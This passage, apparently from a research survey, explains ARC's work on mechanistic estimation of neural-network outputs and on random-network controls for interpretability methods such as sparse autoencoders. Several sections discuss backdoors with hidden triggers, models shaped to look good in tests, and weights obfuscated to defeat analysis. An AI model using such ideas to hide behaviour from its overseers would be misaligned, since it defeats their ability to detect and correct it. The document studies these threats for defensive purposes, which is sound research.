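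The advice could also describe a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. The covariances in the rainbow model are a natural candidate for this description, but the advice would need to list separately any single neuron that responds to a backdoor's trigger. ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated. For example, a model could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is practically impossible to invert. A compact description of the weights might then be less useful than a description of the scrambled output.

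Watching training is central to the plan, and the reason comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to rewrite a program so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the new code except what the program outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, no analysis of the finished weights would be enough. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how the organization hopes to get around this:

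1. Monitor training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophe on the inputs the model will receive.
4. Train the model to lower that probability.

Real users' requests don't follow a Gaussian distribution, which is a separate difficulty. ARC is willing to learn about the requests from samples. It reasons that training could have shaped the model to look good in tests, but nothing has shaped the requests to have that effect.

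*Competing with sampling* states a version of the principle for this plan, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it, takes no more than a constant multiple of its time, and produces good enough advice. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the total compute. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, though developers racing one another may disagree. This version also offers little to outside auditors who receive only the finished weights, because they can't observe the training.

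The estimator would have to use its advice without verifying it. ARC argues that this is acceptable because the guarantee covers the whole process, including the algorithm that produces the advice. Some true advice also can't be checked quickly. For example, if someone tried a vast number of random networks and kept the one with the strangest average output, the algorithm could include this in its advice, but the final weights would contain no short proof of it.

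In ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network, the hidden layer is very wide and has random weights, and only the output layer is trained. ARC doesn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work here, because the output weights can be chosen to make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. Instead, ARC approximates the network's output, before the final nonlinearity, by a polynomial in the inputs, and uses tables of the polynomial's coefficients as the advice. The tables fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator must compete with. ARC believes it can learn them during training.

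The second half of the problem, getting from the coefficients to the average output, is harder. The estimator has to sum an infinite series of products of these tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For hidden layers that are merely large, ARC was still looking for an efficient method when it described the work in 2025. Even a complete solution would cover only networks, like the frozen-layer MLP of Staats and colleagues, whose hidden features are random rather than learned.

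The more recent *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which it must identify structure and pass it to an estimator. It says that good toy examples would be a major success and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

### Evidence from trained networks

Simple versions of the method can work after training. In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) analysed small networks trained on MNIST and on a logic task. Means and covariances captured most of what the inner layers did, although the first layer also used higher-order correlations in the data. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer's team also trained small models this way, with separate input cumulants for each class. For MNIST, that means one summary of the zeros, another of the ones, and so on. These separate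 summaries can describe the images much better than a single summary of all digits.

*An analytic solution to covariance propagation in neural networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) derives covariance formulas for several common nonlinearities and applies them to trained networks. It belongs to a line of research on how uncertainty about an input affects the output. If that uncertainty is small, the network is almost linear over the relevant range, so a Gaussian input gives a nearly Gaussian output. Estimating behaviour over everything users might type is much harder. The paper also concerns typical behaviour, where the neglected higher-order terms may be small, and a method can get the typical output right while missing a one-in-a-million failure.

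In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability that a small transformer's top choice would be a particular unlikely token. One family of methods, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of the rare output. The other, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples them more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both outperformed plain sampling.

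This result is evidence against the idea that fitting a simple distribution to a trained model's activations is enough. But importance sampling needs a search that can find the dangerous inputs. If a secret trigger has no visible effect until it is complete, the search has nothing to guide it towards the trigger. A mechanistic estimate would be most valuable in this case.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

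In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a public competition to find better ways to estimate the average output of every neuron in a random ReLU network from its weights. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. Their scores depended on their error in the last layer and on how much of a fixed compute budget they used. The competition offered $150,000 in prizes across two phases, and submissions to the second closed on 17 October 2026.

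The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling did well. The best methods tended to be variations on it, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a switch from covariance propagation to an improved form of sampling, which scored 23 times better.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, collects evidence on why cumulants failed. ARC's third-order method gave a 46-fold gain at a depth of 4 but only a 1.3-fold gain at a depth of 32, where it also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. One entrant found that each layer passes on errors in the mean at almost full strength, so they accumulate over all 32 layers. Another team found that neurons close to the ReLU's threshold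 tend to cross it together, which a method that treats them separately can't represent. The survey leaves out the leaders, who did not publish and whose squared errors were roughly a hundred times lower than those of the best published entry.

For the second phase, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. The compute budget grew but still allowed only about 65,000 runs of the network, as in the first phase, so the increase did not help sampling. But the ratio of depth to width fell by a factor of eight, which should reduce the error of third-order cumulant propagation about 500-fold according to the conjectured formula.

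The change had the intended effect. In September, *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, described an entry that then ranked about tenth and did roughly 200 times better than plain sampling on the contest's score. ARC's own third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the compute budget, so much of the work went into reducing the compute it needed. 504aldo directed the project, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all the code.

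504aldo discovered by experiment that much of the fourth-order information was proportional to the covariances, with a single constant for each layer. The estimator could therefore reconstruct that information with almost no extra computation. This halved the error, the largest late gain in accuracy. 504aldo fitted the constants to eight of the contest's random networks and did not know why the regularity holds. This is another reason an estimator tuned this way might fail on trained networks, which may not follow the same rule.

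Several participants asked why the contest didn't use trained networks, which are the real goal. The organizers answered that entrants could then spend a lot of compute in advance fitting a model that predicts the average output from the weights, which would be hard to beat with mechanistic methods. They also think a trained network still has all the messiness of a random one, mixed with richer structure, so a method that can't handle random networks has little chance with trained ones. ARC describes starting with random networks as a bet. The spectra of trained matrices give it some support, because much of their bulk still looks random. But one participant objected that the errors in trained networks probably won't look like Gaussian noise with small corrections, and the three-sign example shows how badly such a description can fail.

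## Interpretability scores on trained and randomized networks

ARC's estimators work on random networks but may fail on trained ones. Interpretability methods are meant to show what a network has learned, but some also give convincing results for random networks, which have learned nothing.

### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for this problem in saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's prediction. They randomized the weights of trained classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and checked whether the maps changed.

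The simplest map, the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, changed as it should when the weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map, but the signs of the pixel scores soon lost all relation to the original ones, which someone judging by eye would have missed.

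The result also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. In a photograph of a single bird, the bird's outline looks like a good explanation whether or not the network contributed to it. Text causes a similar problem for language models.

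### How sparse autoencoders and explanation scores work

A language model's activation at one token is a vector x of up to several thousand numbers, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the vector as a sum of directions d from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

An encoder computes the strengths z, most of which are zero. Each strength and its direction form a feature. Researchers train the encoder and the dictionary together to make the approximation as accurate as possible with few active features. They often report the explained variance, which is 1 if the approximation is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activation.

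An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to describe them:

1. Collect the passages in which a feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model what the active tokens have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model and ask it to predict where the feature is active in other passages.
4. Score the description by how often the prediction is right.

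Step 3 has several versions. In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain active tokens. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens are the active ones. In simulation, it predicts the activation strength at every token, which is much more expensive. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

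### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on altered versions of the same models. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. For each SAE, they scored 100 randomly chosen features, using a 70-billion-weight Llama model to write the descriptions and make the predictions.

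| Altered version | What it keeps from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Saved copy from before training | The design only |
| All weights redrawn | The mean and variance of each matrix |
| All weights redrawn except embeddings | The above, plus the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions |
| Noise inputs | All the weights, but every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs |

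At the largest model size, the fuzzing scores of the trained network and the three randomized ones overlapped, while scores with noise inputs were near chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The randomized networks' reconstruction quality was also broadly closer to the trained network's than to that of the version with noise inputs. At the smallest model size, the randomized networks scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

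Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models, and the pattern did not change. In the one-billion-weight model, a far smaller dictionary with only four active features reconstructed the activations much worse but had about the same explanation scores, so these scores are also a poor measure of SAE quality. The researchers repeated the measurements with five random seeds only for the smallest model, so they could have missed small differences in the larger ones.

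Another common measure, loss recovered, is based on how well a model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It cannot answer the question because a random network predicts text very poorly with either the real activations or the reconstruction.

Token entropy was the measure that did separate trained from random networks. It measures how widely a feature's activity is spread across tokens. A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

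The noise version had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. Its features were active on many unrelated tokens, and the descriptions failed to predict when. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high explanation scores, and averaging the scores over all features hides this difference.

The paper's sample of features from the largest model shows the same contrast. Each of the nine examples from randomized networks was active on a single token, such as "trainers", "Fest" or "tasks". One from the trained network was active on phrases about economic development. The written descriptions can obscure this difference. In a fully randomized network, one feature was active on "Stark", but the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only that description might conclude that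 the random network had a concept of authority.

### Why random networks have interpretable features

The high scores depend on each token having the same vector every time it occurs. The noise version keeps all the trained weights but lacks this consistency, and its features become unexplainable. A random network with consistent token vectors scores much better.

Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular to each other, and they stay almost perpendicular when multiplied by a random square matrix. Skip connections also carry each token's vector past every block. An SAE can therefore find a direction for the word "Stark" at any depth, and the feature is easy to describe because it depends on one word.

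Random weights can preserve more complicated patterns too. Suppose each input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. After multiplication by a random matrix W,

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths z are as sparse as before, and only the directions have changed. The SAE learns its directions from the activations, so it can find the new ones. Heap and colleagues also passed word vectors through a small random MLP, and an SAE could then represent the resulting vectors with fewer features at the same accuracy. Random networks may therefore create some sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

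Trained networks also carry structure from their inputs that they do not use. The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a model with two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve, although the model treats them as independent. The activations still trace the curve, so an SAE would find it. The post calls such findings features of the activations rather than features of the model, and predicts that SAEs will find many of them. Comparing the model with a random network would help identify the curve as this kind of feature, because it would appear in both.

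### Random dictionaries on a trained network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reversed the experiment by keeping the network trained and making part of the SAE random. This tests whether the SAE's learning matters, not whether the network has learned anything.

The first experiment used artificial data with known features. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth found 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

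They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B under three kinds of restriction. The first froze the dictionary directions at random values. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The third froze the encoder's weights at random values, which then largely determined when each feature was active. The table gives averages for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active features.

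| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions partly free | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a property of a text, such as whether a review is positive. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

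Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures use whichever baseline did best on each measure, and the editing figure comes from the SAE with partly free directions, which is not a random control. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given target typically has a cosine of only about 0.09, so this SAE had plenty of room to learn. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered its editing score only to 0.681, but even that limit allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a perpendicular learned direction.

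The editing scores should also be compared with 0.5 rather than 0, because they average how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Relative to 0.5, the SAE with frozen directions achieved little, and the fully trained one clearly did better. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512, so the small gap between it and the baselines there is little evidence about random directions.

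The probing result is the strongest evidence for the paper's conclusion. The SAE with frozen directions achieved 87% of the fully trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With so many features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance.

Having many directions also helps with reconstruction. By a rough calculation, the best-matching 160 of 73,728 random directions would explain a little over 40% of the variance of unstructured activations with 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze uniformly random directions, the SAE explained 43%. The 57% in the table comes from directions drawn with the covariance of real activations, so this control contains some information about the network.

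### Testing a finding against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many regions that some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test to catch similar errors in interpretability:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
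2. Randomize the network B times and apply the same method to each version.
3. Count how many random versions score at least as high as the trained one.
4. Calculate p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With fewer than 19, it is above 0.05, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from activations. At every layer of BERT, probes could distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of the model. So at least five of those random networks matched the trained one at each layer. Words like "awful" reveal a lot about sentiment, and a random network passes them on, so the result doesn't mean that BERT represents nothing about sentiment.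 For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random blocks lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while trained blocks raised it slightly. The difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random results, so it was real, but most of the geographical information was in the embeddings. Comparing the trained network only with guessing would not have separated the embeddings' contribution from that of the blocks.

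The choice of random network therefore depends on the claim being tested, as with the matrix-level controls described earlier. Redrawing all the weights tests whether training contributed anything, while redrawing all but the embeddings tests whether the trained blocks contributed. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests redrawing a single block or using a partly trained copy.

### Abstractness and causal tests

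High scores on random networks show that a test is too easy to prove that a trained network's features are real, but they don't show that those features are false. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation, since single-token features are the easiest for a language model to describe.

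Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) compared trained and random networks. The researchers shuffled the entries of each matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not interpret the others. According to Heap and colleagues, explanation scores did separate trained from random networks in that study. They also cite work on chess in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork depends on the arrangement of several pieces, so a random network can't just copy it from one token.

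*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features in five models and found that single-token features were concentrated in the first layer. But in the randomized Pythia models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. To measure abstractness, a researcher could therefore leave single-token features out of the average, or score only features that respond to the same word in one context and not in another.

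Causal tests use information that was not available to the SAE, which learns from the activations of one layer without access to the weights after it. The Anthropic researchers argued that if strengthening a feature for Arabic text makes the model write Arabic, the effect must be a property of the model. When they strengthened features, the generated text matched the features' interpretations. They also had a language model predict, from each feature's description, which tokens the feature made more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features, compared with 58% for individual neurons and 50% for guessing.

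A causal test needs a random control as well. Michael A. (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, pushed the activations of three language models along SAE directions and along random directions, with the same amount of distortion. The SAE directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks, but the random ones did not, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in any model. The models were therefore sensitive to something specific about the SAE directions. The reason may simply be that activations vary a lot along these directions. Random directions drawn with the covariance of real activations would test this.

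The same experiments contradicted some of the features' descriptions. Certain features seemed to represent the model's disclaimers about being an AI, based on the passages that activated them most. But when Michael A. strengthened them, Qwen switched to a contemplative tone and Gemma began to speak as "we". A direction can pass a causal test against random directions even if its label is wrong.

Causal tests can also support several explanations at once. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network that copies its input into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either neuron leaves the output unchanged, so A alone and B alone each seem to explain the behaviour. Setting each neuron to 0 and to 1, independently of the other and of the input, would show that both are connected to the output.

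### Reporting the excess over a control

Researchers can make a score more informative by reporting how far it exceeds its random control:

excess = average score − average score of the control

The excess needs a margin of error based on repeated runs. Korznikov and colleagues ran each SAE with three random seeds. At layer 12 of Gemma, probing accuracy averaged 0.721 for the fully trained SAE, with a standard deviation of 0.026, and 0.692 for the one with frozen directions, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The excess is 0.029, and its standard error is

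√(0.026²/3 + 0.014²/3) = 0.017

With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 standard errors in each direction. The table shows the same calculation for all three measures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions frozen | Excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.282 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.029 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
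| Causal editing | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.554 ± 0.028 | 0.166 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

The fully trained SAE is clearly better at reconstruction and editing. For probing, the interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that the two SAEs are equal, since the true excess could be as large as 0.08, more than a third of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. More runs would narrow the interval, as would comparing the SAEs seed by seed, if runs with the same seed start from the same random directions and see the data in the same order.

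These seeds cover only the variation from training the SAE. A study that uses random networks as its control should also sample several networks, because a single one could happen to score unusually high or low. Training one SAE on each of five random networks would be more informative than training five SAEs on the same random network.

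## Which departures from randomness need an explanation

A trained network differs from a random one in more measurable ways than anyone has time to explain. ARC has tried to work out which differences must have a reason, starting from an intuition that many mathematicians share.

### The no-coincidence principle

Most mathematicians believe that each digit makes up 10% of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. If 3s made up 11% instead, they would be astonished and look for a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this attitude the no-coincidence principle: when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

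ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) applies this to neural networks. A trained language model predicts text far better than almost any network with random weights. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap, so something about the structure of the weights must.

Not every unlikely fact needs an explanation, because there are so many facts to check that some will be true by chance. Hilton, who works at ARC, compares how unlikely a statement is with how many bits it takes to specify. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 statements. If each had a 1% chance of being true, about ten would be true by chance. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a 1% chance is 6.6 bits, fewer than the ten needed to specify the statement. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it has clearly more bits of surprise than it takes to specify.

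### A version that could be wrong

Gowers's principle is too vague to refute, so ARC proposed a precise version about reversible circuits. In these circuits, every step can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. For a circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, the "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of an output ending in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of them would have one. The chance that none do is

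(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have this property. One that flips every bit has it, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

ARC conjectures that every such circuit has a structure that someone could point out briefly. More exactly, there should be a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short string of advice, with two properties:

- For every circuit that has the coincidence, some advice makes the program accept.
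- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The program may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the coincidence. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. About 37% of circuits with this structure have the coincidence, so the structure makes it unsurprising. The program has to accept that 37%, and it may be unable to distinguish them from the circuits that lack the coincidence.

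An earlier draft of the conjecture used circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. This failed because many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, and because a program could check the property well enough by running the circuit on a few inputs. A good test case therefore needs a property that is extremely unlikely in a random circuit and that sampling can't confirm.

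To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast checking program either misses some circuits with the coincidence or accepts more than 1% of random ones. A single inexplicable circuit would not be enough, because a program could include a list of exceptions. ARC says a refutation might lead it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction, unless the refutation only exploited a flaw in the conjecture's wording.

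A proof is unlikely too. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. ARC suspects that even the 99% version, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

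### Why plain ReLU networks are a poor baseline

The calculation for circuits treats the outputs for different inputs as independent. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when this is nearly true of random neural networks. They assume very wide networks with Gaussian weights, scaled so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. Outputs for different inputs then become nearly independent as depth increases exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard Gaussian is zero.

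The reason is visible after a single layer. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, their correlation after the next layer is

(average of f)² / (average of f²)

For the ReLU, this ratio is 0.159/0.5, or 0.32. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even unrelated inputs produce activations with the same positive average, and the correlation grows with every layer. Subtracting 0.399 from the ReLU's output makes its average zero. If we apply the formulas repeatedly to two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation rises to about 0.90 after ten ordinary ReLU layers but falls to about 0.05 after ten shifted ones. Tanh outputs also average zero.

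Suppose a neuron's input is positive for all 1,000 test inputs. If its values across the test inputs were independent, the probability of this would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If every pair of values had a correlation of 0.9, it would happen about one time in seven. Someone who assumed independence in a deep ReLU network would therefore look for an unnecessary explanation. Random ReLU networks still work as random controls, because measurements of them include the same correlations.

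The theorem requires width to grow exponentially with depth for most nonlinearities, and its proof relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width. The remaining dependence between outputs also shrinks more slowly than it does in random reversible circuits.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of ARC's conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. As stated, this doesn't seem rare enough. If the outputs are independent, each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so the chance that none does is again about 37%. No program could accept every network with this property and still reject 99% of random ones. Checking only half of the outputs would fix this. With n = 40, we would then expect about a million inputs to give all-negative values, so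 it would be extraordinary if none did. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### Local volume

A trained network's surprise can also be measured directly, by asking how likely the random initialization is to produce a network that behaves the same way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this probability the local volume. They estimate it as follows:

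1. Start at the trained weights and choose a random direction in the space of all weights.
2. Find how far the weights can move in that direction before the network's predictions change by a set amount. The amount is usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, averaged over a set of inputs.
3. Repeat for many directions.
4. Combine the distances r into a volume, which is proportional to the average of rᴺ for a network with N weights. With Gaussian initialization, weight each point along the way by its probability density.

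The estimate covers only networks that can be reached in a straight line without crossing the limit. It leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere, such as one with its neurons in a different order.

The larger problem is that almost every run gives a volume estimate that is far too low. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the region of similar behaviour is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. It has the same volume as a sphere of radius 10. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it can go, so the measured distance is nearly always about 1.41. Because the volume scales with the millionth power of the distance, the estimate is too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. The average over all possible directions would be correct, but it depends on directions so rare that no realistic sample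 includes them.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce this bias by choosing flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling. They find these directions using the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps for each weight. Large overestimates are very unlikely (the chance of being too high by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 10⁻ᵐ), so they can treat the largest estimate as the most accurate, but they don't know how far it is from the truth.

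For a 31-million-weight Pythia model, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. Storing each weight at 16 bits would take only 0.5 billion, so the estimate is clearly not a count of what the model has learned. The low bias probably explains part of the excess. Weight growth can also contribute. If every weight grows by a factor g, the growth alone adds

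((g² − 1)/2 − ln g) / ln 2

bits per weight, even if the network tolerates proportionally larger changes. For the 3.5-fold growth in query and key matrices described earlier, this is 6.3 bits.

Comparisons between similar networks are more useful than the absolute numbers. Pythia's local volume dropped rapidly early in training and then kept shrinking smoothly, as expected if the model was learning increasingly specific behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to do well on its training images but badly on a set of other images. This "poisoned" network ended with a smaller local volume than a normal one, even when they measured both on training images that the two handled equally well. But the poisoned network's volume was larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, so a single measurement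 without a matched comparison would mean little.

These results fit the volume hypothesis, which holds that training finds networks that generalize well mainly because they take up more of weight space. The hypothesis does not require every good solution to be in a large region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that there might be larger regions that training never finds, because smaller ones can be far more numerous. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient-based training with random sampling in networks with binary weights. Gradient-based training usually generalized better, but its advantage generally shrank as training data grew. That supports a role for volume, although networks with binary weights differ greatly from language models.

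Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume will eventually help detect backdoors, but one of their observations shows why this could be difficult. Several pixels in their handwritten-digit dataset were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the measured behaviour. A backdoor triggered by one of those pixels could use those weights without changing the local volume.

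### Surprise accounting

Local volume gives the size of the surprise without explaining it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a way to judge explanations in the same unit:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Every fact that an explanation relies on takes bits to state, so a detail is worth adding only if it reduces surprise by more bits than it takes to state.

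ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight bits and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which adds up to 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR removes much of the surprise. The complete explanation is that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs, so the OR gate that combines them always outputs TRUE.

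| Facts in the explanation | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The above, and how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The above, and an AND in one half always faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row is barely better than the second, but it makes the fourth possible. A search that accepted only large immediate gains might have stopped too early.

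The number of bits assigned to an observation depends on what counts as random. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit because ARC assumes that AND and OR were equally likely, and it would count as more if there were a wider choice of gates. Real networks have no obvious equivalent of this assumption.

ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise, measured in bits, is no greater than the number of bits of selection that produced the behaviour. Choosing the best of 1,024 random networks is ten bits of selection. Training involves much more selection, but never more than the number of bits needed to store the weights. If a network has simply memorized facts, a list of those facts may be the best explanation available, and ARC would accept it.

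### Three tiny networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies this standard to a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. In the family ARC has studied most, each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and then must output the position of the second-largest. The smallest network in this family has two neurons and ten weights. It reads only two numbers, so it just has to find the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

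ARC's analysis also led to a perfect version built by hand. If a and b are the current values of the two neurons and x is the next number, the new values are

ReLU(−a + b + x)  and  ReLU(a − b − x)

Both neurons start at zero. An input of 3 changes them to (3, 0), and a following input of 1 changes them to (0, 2). The network then compares the two neurons. If the second neuron is larger, as it is here, the smaller number came second.

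The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. Its final score is always a multiple of the first number minus a multiple of the second, and the two multipliers depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. ARC's explanation has four steps:

1. Rescale each neuron so that its input weight is +1 or −1, and adjust its other weights to compensate. The network behaves exactly as before, so this costs nothing.
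2. Check the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1. This costs 14 bits.
3. In four of the regions, check which multiplier is larger, at a cost of 4 bits.
4. In the other two regions, check that the multipliers are equal to within one part in 2,048. This costs 11 bits per region, or 22 in total.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains, because the explanation also predicts the error rate. The small mismatch in step 4 gives about 1 error in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

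ARC says that 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to make the multipliers nearly equal, but it did not measure that selection. The firm upper limit is much higher, at 320 bits if each weight takes up 32 bits, so the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

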